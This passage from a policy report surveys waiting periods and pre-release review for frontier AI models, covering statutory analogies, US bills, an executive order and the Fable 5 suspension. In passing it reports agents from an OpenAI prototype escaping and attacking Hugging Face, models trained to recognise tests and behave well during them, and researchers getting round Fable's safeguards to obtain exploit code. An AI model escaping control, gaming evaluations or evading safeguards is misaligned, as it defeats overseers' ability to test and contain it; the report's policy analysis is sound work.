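Most waiting periods apply only to a model's release, but a developer may use the model on its own computers for months before then. A pre-release wait of any length would not have applied to the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face (case C).

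### Waiting periods in other statutes

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days, or 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If the agencies demand more documents, the companies must wait until 30 days after they supply them (10 days for a cash tender offer), so answering slowly lengthens the wait. When the wait ends, the companies may merge unless an agency has persuaded a court to stop them. This statutory "waiting period" works as a review window because the agencies can end it as soon as they are satisfied.

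The Securities Act of 1933 has a similar rule for companies that want to sell new shares to the public. A company files a registration statement, which takes effect on the 20th day unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allows an earlier date. An amendment normally restarts the 20 days. In practice, most companies file a notice that postpones the date until the SEC's staff have finished their review, partly because the SEC can issue a stop order against a misleading registration statement. As a result, companies with a legal right to go ahead after 20 days almost always wait for the SEC's approval. AI developers might also delay releases if they feared the consequences of releasing a model while a regulator still had questions.

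The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. At first, the manufacturer could begin if the EPA did nothing in that time. In 2016, Congress kept the 90-day period but required the EPA to reach a decision on the chemical's risk before production starts. The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the manufacturer's fee, but the manufacturer still has to wait for the decision.

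A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plans and safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, unless the FDA lets it start sooner. The trial may then begin unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, which lasts until the agency lifts it. Selling the drug requires a separate approval, usually years later. A comparable rule for AI would apply before a developer's first dangerous tests as well as before release. It could have covered OpenAI's July 2026 tests of hacking ability, but a reviewer would still have had to notice that the agents could escape.

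### A minimum time for testing

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, has written about a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. Such a rule addresses competition between developers. If two companies would each prefer to test for two months but fear that the other will release first, both may settle for two weeks. A legal minimum that applied to both would remove that fear, but not the fear that a company in a country without the rule will release first.

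The rule would need to define what counts as testing as well as how long it must last. Otherwise, a company could meet a two-month minimum by running one automated test and leaving the model idle for the rest of the period, or by testing an early version and releasing a different one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a minimum for evaluators' working time. Its Appendix 3.4 calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods" (quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure as the time often needed to assess a substantially new system.

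Evaluators could spend the 20 days on a nearly finished model while the developer prepared its launch, so the period need not delay release. No EU official has to approve the result. The word "most" also allows for shorter evaluations. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, whose duties bind them whether or not they sign. The Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets its computing threshold, or after they learn that it will, but they can release the model without waiting for a reply.

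### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration favoured very light regulation of AI until a scare over Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release.

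The framework has three parts. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this with help from classified tests. The developer can then give the government access to the model. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

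The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says the 30 days run until broader release. The law firm Pillsbury says they run until the partners get the model, and the order's wording supports that reading. The order does not require a gap between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could follow it and still release the model to everyone a day after its partners received it.

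The 30 days are also a maximum, and the whole framework is voluntary, so a developer that gave the government five days, or none, would still comply with the order. A draft reportedly asked for 90 days, and companies reportedly wanted 14. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House abruptly postponed the signing in late May.

The tests that determine whether a model is covered measure only its cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside the framework.

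The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before release. This may reflect the limits of presidential power as well as the president's preference. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), written a month earlier, doubted that any existing law would let him require developers to undergo a review, and recommended a voluntary testing period instead. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, welcomed the order but objected that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

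Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* raises a different objection, which also applies to mandatory reviews. It questions whether the government has enough expert staff to test frontier models well. Senior officials dismissed a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing office, within days of his hiring, and many of its other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos. If the reviewer lacks expert staff, a review window lets models through with little scrutiny, and an approval regime delays them without making them safer. A minimum wait would be less affected, because the developer's own staff and outside evaluators could use the time.

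### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another 30-day review in July 2026. He wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the securities industry that polices brokers under the SEC's supervision. Axios reports that he hoped it would be working before the end of the year.

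In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks developers to share their models, voluntarily at first, "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) reports the period as "at least 30 days". A developer who handed over a model one week before launch would satisfy Hassabis's wording but not Fortune's.

Once the body's tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The plan would therefore turn a voluntary review into required approval, and no fixed number of days would guarantee a release. The body would use benchmarks, which it would update, to decide which models count as frontier models. This avoids a computing threshold that becomes outdated, but developers would have to test a model before knowing whether the rule applied. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*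 (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate in 2023 for testing before release, supports the plan. He particularly likes the role it gives to independent experts, because both companies and the government may have conflicts of interest. But a reader commenting below his post points out a problem with any fixed test. Developers who know the test in advance can train a model to recognise it and behave well, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut emissions during official tests. Secret and changing tests would make this harder, but a company that failed one might reasonably complain that it could not tell what standard it had missed.

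That difficulty is worse for an approval regime than for a minimum wait, because a developer has a strong reason to train its model specifically to pass the test when passing is worth billions of dollars in sales.

### Mandatory review before release

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules for the models the bill covers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a new or substantially modified model before releasing it, together with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

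Under a bill that Representative Gottheimer announced in September, the NSA would have 30 days to check a model before its release, and the government could extend this once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer aiming to release a model on 1 March 2027 would have to submit it by 30 January, or by 31 December 2026 to allow for the extension.

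Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so a developer that rejected them could not simply wait out the 60 days. In that respect the bill creates an approval regime. But if the government fails to finish the review in time, the developer may release the model, as under a review window. This protects developers from indefinite delay. It also means a model is more likely to be released without a finished review if it is hard to assess or arrives when the agency is busy with others.

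The drafters could have copied the 2016 chemicals law and kept the model off the market until the agency decided. They could also have paused the waiting period whenever a developer was slow to supply information, as the merger law does. Commerce's rules may matter because a developer could give the NSA incomplete access on day 1 and the rest on day 25, leaving little time for tests.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but cannot replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His argument is good for weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. The bill would do less about a model that escapes its developer's control before release. Its duty applies only before deployment, so it would apparently not have covered OpenAI's prototype in case C.

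Two earlier U.S. Senate bills also make release conditional. S. 2938, a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A 2024 bill, which lapsed, would have created a federal office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the release of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

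### Powers to stop a model without a waiting period

The best-known House bill would let developers release a frontier model without a waiting period. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, "before, or concurrently with" deploying it.

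Giving the model to trusted partners who use it would normally trigger the report, because they count as third parties, unlike people who receive it mainly to evaluate it. If security requires a confidential release, the developer can send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later.

The bill would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

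An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the danger is too close, the order comes first.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
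4. While it is still in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, based on a full written finding.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A developer could therefore face 135 days of suspension before the first renewal. For up to 45 of those days, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if deliberate, bring a prison sentence of up to 10 years.

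The Secretary can use this power before a release only if somebody warns the department in time, and the report may come too late. The FRONTIER Act partly fills the gap by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier. This requirement covers developers that, over the previous 36 months, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier reports at least every six months and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. It must also examine risks from models that the company uses only internally. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, so the government might not learn of a danger from their models until the day of release.

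The bill has an advantage in case C because it applies whether or not a model has been released. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But OpenAI disclosed the attack two days after it detected suspicious activity, so this deadline would have changed little unless its earlier warnings were enough to start the 72 hours. The Secretary could have stopped the prototype only by finding a risk far larger than the damage to Hugging Face.

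Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a simpler power in the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The requirement to keep a working switch is useful even if the rest of the bill fails, because an order to stop a model achieves nothing if its developer cannot stop it.

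### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

In 2025 Anthropic proposed a rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their tests when they release a model. By June 2026 it wanted the government to have more power, and its Advanced AI Framework proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, finds that the framework sets out obligations for developers but describes the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. That makes it hard to place among the four kinds. Preemption could take effect at once, but a review cannot start on time if nobody has decided which models need one or who will carry it out. In September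 OpenAI also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill, which its representatives showed to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of what Politico learned about the bill in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators examine them periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from one of the listed dangers would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

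To stop the model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it. There would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The reported terms do not include a fixed wait before release.

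The thresholds in Anthropic's draft are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedures differ. The House bill lets the Secretary stop a model, and the developer can go to court afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until a judge agrees to stop it. This protects developers from mistaken or politically motivated orders, a real concern for Anthropic because, as CNA notes, the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Each text would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to stop a model over such a risk.

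Waiting for a judge delays the response when the danger is real. If agents were spreading across other companies' servers, even a ruling within two days might come too late. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days while a judge considered the evidence.

The table compares the main measures. The entries on internal use for the American AI Security Act and Anthropic's draft are inferred from reported terms.

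| Measure | Kind | Time | When the time ends | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Minimum time for evaluators | At least 20 business days in most cases | No official decision needed | Uncertain |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary review, then staged release | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Developer may go ahead | Not covered |
| Hassabis's plan | Voluntary review, later approval | Up to 30 days at first | Release at first; later only with a pass | Review tied to release |
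| American AI Security Act | Approval, with release if the government is late | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release allowed if the review is unfinished | Apparently not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Report, with emergency orders | No wait; orders last up to 45 days, then 90 | Order ends unless replaced or renewed | Covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation, with suspension by a judge | No fixed wait reported | Model stays available unless a judge acts | Apparently covered |

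### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, no US federal statute required a frontier developer to wait before releasing a model. California's SB 53 was in force, but like the FRONTIER Act it requires only that developers publish a report before or at the time of release. The EU AI Act was also law, although the 20 business days appear only in the voluntary Code. The June executive order was in effect, but it instructed federal agencies and placed no duty on developers. The bills and the plans of Hassabis, OpenAI and Anthropic were proposals.

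The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the House sent the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed before the next Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and supporters will probably have to introduce them again.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will control the committees that decide which AI bills move forward. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and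 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down, so a mandatory waiting period would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI with few people involved. The changes they list do not include a waiting period.

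Trahan's version could still affect waiting periods because it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could therefore require a review before release even if Congress had not. The original bill would stop states from requiring approval before release to deal with catastrophic risk. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, which makes it more likely that one of them will try to require a review.

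## What time before release buys and what it costs

The argument for a waiting period rests on three claims. Good tests take longer than many developers now allow. A delay gives people time to repair their software before criminals can use a new model to attack it. And a rule that binds every developer lets each of them test for longer without losing customers to a faster rival. But a delay also keeps a useful model from its users, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents.

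### How long outside testers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. A Financial Times article from April 2025, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reports that testers had six months. One tester said that some dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into the work.

Later testers often had much less time. miclchen collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, including these:

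| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
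| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 came close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks.

The list is a rough guide, because miclchen drafted it with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. It also leaves out every release for which nobody disclosed a period. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven, because that model's figure covers a long programme of testing by many experts, while most of the later figures cover a single organisation's study. OpenAI's outside testers, for instance, began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

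The release of Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that testers can run out of time. Anthropic gave a first version to Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment.

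OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation helps with tests that a computer can run thousands of times overnight, but not when an evaluator still has to invent the experiment. Other tests are slow because they need specialist material. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models on subjects such as virology, to find out how much they could help a determined criminal. According to the article, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. A longer waiting period would give a developer time for such work, but it would still have to pay for the experts, data and computing power.

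The article also reports that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models and then updated the models before release. OpenAI called the tested versions "basically identical" to the ones it launched. A developer would not need to make that claim if the waiting period began only when it handed over the finished model.

Adding staff can replace some of the waiting time before a release. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards against hacking. Outsiders still reported a way around those safeguards within three days of the launch.

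### What defenders did with a head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to a group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic called this staged release Project Glasswing.

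Forty-five days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

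Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone patches it and users install the patch. Anthropic acknowledges that people now struggle to verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model finds them. Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. Mozilla's patches show that a well-organised team can act quickly, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

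If the partners could repair 100 serious flaws a week, they would fix about 430 of the 10,000 in 30 days and need nearly two years to fix them all. A short delay could still prevent a lot of harm if they repaired the most dangerous flaws first. To speed up the work, Anthropic has released a product that scans code and suggests patches, and it offers its search tools to trusted security teams on request, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

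Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, keeping it from the public achieved less than Anthropic claims, because attackers could have found the same flaws with another model.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the time before attackers catch up a "defenders window" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A minimum wait that kept the model from everyone outside the developer would waste part of that window, because defenders could not use the model either. The experience of Glasswing therefore supports a staged release much more than a minimum wait.

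### Why a developer may not wait alone

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for OpenAI's shorter tests. A simple example shows how competition can shorten testing even when every company would prefer to test for longer.

Suppose two developers have similar models, and each can test for either two weeks or six. If they release at the same time, each earns $1 billion from the launch, whichever date they choose. If one releases four weeks before the other, it earns $1.3 billion and the slower company earns $700 million. Testing for six weeks instead of two would save a company $150 million in accidents, repairs and lost customers.

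If a developer's rival tests for six weeks, the developer gets $1.15 billion by also testing for six weeks and $1.3 billion by testing for two. If the rival tests for two weeks, the developer gets $850 million by testing for six weeks and $1 billion by testing for two. A developer gets more from two weeks of testing in both cases, so both companies choose that and get $1 billion each. If a law required six weeks, each would get $1.15 billion.

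The law would be unnecessary if longer tests saved each company more than $300 million, because each would then run them whatever its rival did. Stronger liability would increase the saving. If longer tests saved the companies less than the delay cost them, they would oppose the law, although the public might still gain from it.

Nobody outside the companies can say how closely the example matches the real figures. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and the claim in *Raine* that tests were rushed is an allegation. But developers have described the same problem. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that technical work inside companies will not be enough without shared standards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) asks for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

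### Calculating the best wait

Testers usually find the easy flaws first, so each extra week of testing prevents less harm than the week before. If each week of delay causes about the same loss, the best time to release the model is when the harm that another week of testing would prevent falls below that loss.

Let H now stand for the expected harm that testing could prevent, with its probability already included. B is what a month's delay costs the developer and its users together, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of months that testers need to find about 63 per cent of the flaws. If the testers find flaws in proportion to the number still hidden, the share they have found after t months is 1 − e^(−t/τ). The net gain from waiting is

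net gain = H × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) − B × t

The harm prevented by a little more testing is (H ÷ τ) × e^(−t/τ) per month, and it costs B per month. The two are equal at

best wait = τ × ln(H ÷ (B × τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If H is no larger than B × τ, the best wait is zero.

If H is $4 billion, B is $1 billion a month and τ is one month, the best wait is ln 4 months, or about 42 days (1.39 months). By then the testers have found three quarters of the flaws and prevented $3 billion of expected harm, at a cost of $1.39 billion. If H is only $1 billion, even the first day of waiting costs as much as it saves, so the developer should release the model at once.

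A frequent objection to waiting periods is that a fixed number of days fits no particular model. The formula shows how large the mismatch can be. With B and τ unchanged, and 30 days counted as one month:

| Harm that testing could prevent | Best wait | Net gain from the best wait | Net gain from 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | $0 | −$0.37 billion |
| $4 billion | 42 days | $1.61 billion | $1.53 billion |
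| $20 billion | 91 days | $16.0 billion | $11.6 billion |

A 30-day rule is nearly ideal for the middle model, wasteful for the first and much too short for the third. It loses $370 million on the first, which is fairly safe, but gains $11.6 billion on the third, which is very dangerous. If officials could not tell these two kinds of model apart, making both wait would still produce a net gain as long as there were no more than about 31 safe models for each dangerous one. If they could, a review window would let them clear the safe ones for early release.

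Both faster and slower testing can shorten the best wait. If testers worked twice as fast, so that τ was half a month, the best wait for the $4 billion model would fall from 42 days to 32. If they worked so slowly that τ was four months, it would fall to zero, because each month of delay would cost more than the harm it prevented. Waiting therefore makes little sense for a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

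A developer that expected to pay only a tenth of the harm would count H as $400 million instead of $4 billion. It would then do best to release immediately, even if its own share of the cost of delay were only $400 million a month.

The formula leaves out a great deal:

- Nobody knows H before the tests. Raising it tenfold, from $4 billion to $40 billion, lengthens the best wait from 42 days to 112.
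- The developer may not be able to repair what the testers find, as the unpatched flaws from Glasswing show.
- A month's delay may cost more at one time than another, for instance just before a rival's launch.
- The model may cause harm inside the company while everyone waits.
- Some dangers appear only once many people use the model.

Early results should also change the length of the wait. If two weeks of thorough tests reveal nothing serious, H was probably smaller than people feared, and there is less reason to continue. If they reveal a new danger every day, the developer should keep testing past the legal minimum.

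### Whether people learn more from waiting or from use

Two papers by economists give different advice about the speed of AI adoption, mainly because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) favours delay. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

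Their example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology will prove disastrous. Any disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it. Under these assumptions, it would be best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raised growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raised growth to 3.8 per cent.

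Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. They find that private companies adopt it too early because they count only the damage they will suffer themselves.

Their argument gives little direct support to a 30-day wait. In their example, a month without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to about 19.93 per cent, so society learns almost nothing about the risk. The result supports spreading the technology through the economy slowly, over decades, with the most dangerous uses last. The case for a short wait before release depends on what testers can discover in a few weeks, which their model does not include.

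Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, though they accept that early use might speed up learning in practice. Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, harm comes to light only through use, and wider use makes it more likely that someone will notice it.

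Suppose that a technology brings $1 billion of benefit in each of two periods, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does $3 billion of damage in each. The first period has an expected loss of $200 million ($1 billion minus 40 per cent of $3 billion), so a regulator that ignored what it could learn from use would forbid it. But full use in the first period would reveal whether the technology was harmful, and the regulator could withdraw it before the second if it was. The second period would then have an expected gain of $600 million (60 per cent of $1 billion), which more than covers the first period's loss.

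The answer changes if nobody can withdraw the technology, because the second period then also includes a 40 per cent chance of a $2 billion net loss. The expected total over both periods becomes a loss of $400 million. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who is optimistic about the technology should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow limited use to learn from it.

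Gans uses the term "lab learning" for finding a technology's harms before anyone adopts it, rather than through use. A regulator who can learn this way has no reason to hurry, and has a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks lab learning works for physical products and medicines but is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change people's behaviour once millions use it.

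The disagreement is therefore partly about which harm a rule is meant to prevent. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer or give useful advice about a pathogen, and the release of a pathogen cannot be undone. A waiting period suits these dangers, but it suits case A less well because the harm there may develop over months of conversation with a vulnerable teenager.

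Rare failures are also hard to find before release. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of producing one. Testers would need about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such replies on its first day.

But discovering failures this way exposes the people who receive those 100 replies to harm. A staged release can find some of these failures with fewer people at risk, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments for a similar reason. However, the developer has to choose first users who are likely to reveal the danger in question. A group of banks and software companies will find flaws in code but reveal very little about how a chatbot affects a lonely 14-year-old.

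### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced one delay and requested another. Both show the benefits and drawbacks of waiting a few weeks, although neither was a statutory waiting period.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, nine weeks after it gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners. On the same day it gave a few of the partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

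On the Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order followed at about 5.30 p.m. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it. The bureau used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, wherever they lived.

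The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no specific details of the government's concern.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. It also interrupts harmless requests from programmers more often.

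The danger that justified the suspension may have been small. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it names the models and describes the test, so others could check much of it. If Anthropic is right, the public lost Fable for 19 days while criminals could get the same help elsewhere. Partners also lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, at a time when they were using such models to repair software.

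A review before release would probably have been less disruptive. If Amazon's researchers had examined Fable in May, Anthropic could have trained the new filter before any customer relied on the model. But someone would have had to decide how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed scale for that. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Fable bypass would score low on added capability.

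### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI agreed to delay the launch of GPT-5.6. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked it to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

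The preview began on 26 June and the public release followed on 9 July, a delay of 13 days. OpenAI promised to keep testing during the preview but named no particular flaw it needed time to fix. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a wider release.

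The drawbacks of this delay are easier to see than the benefits. Nearly all of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days. The wait helped only if tests revealed something or partners repaired something in that time, and OpenAI's promise of further tests doesn't show that either happened. The delay was less disruptive than Fable's suspension, though, because nobody lost a model they were already using.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who writes Hyperdimensional, criticised both decisions in late June. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. Ball argued that the executive order of 2 June had created a licensing system in practice, although the order called the process voluntary. He wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, and that the officials had no standard. He predicted that they would refuse every request for a general release until they had one.

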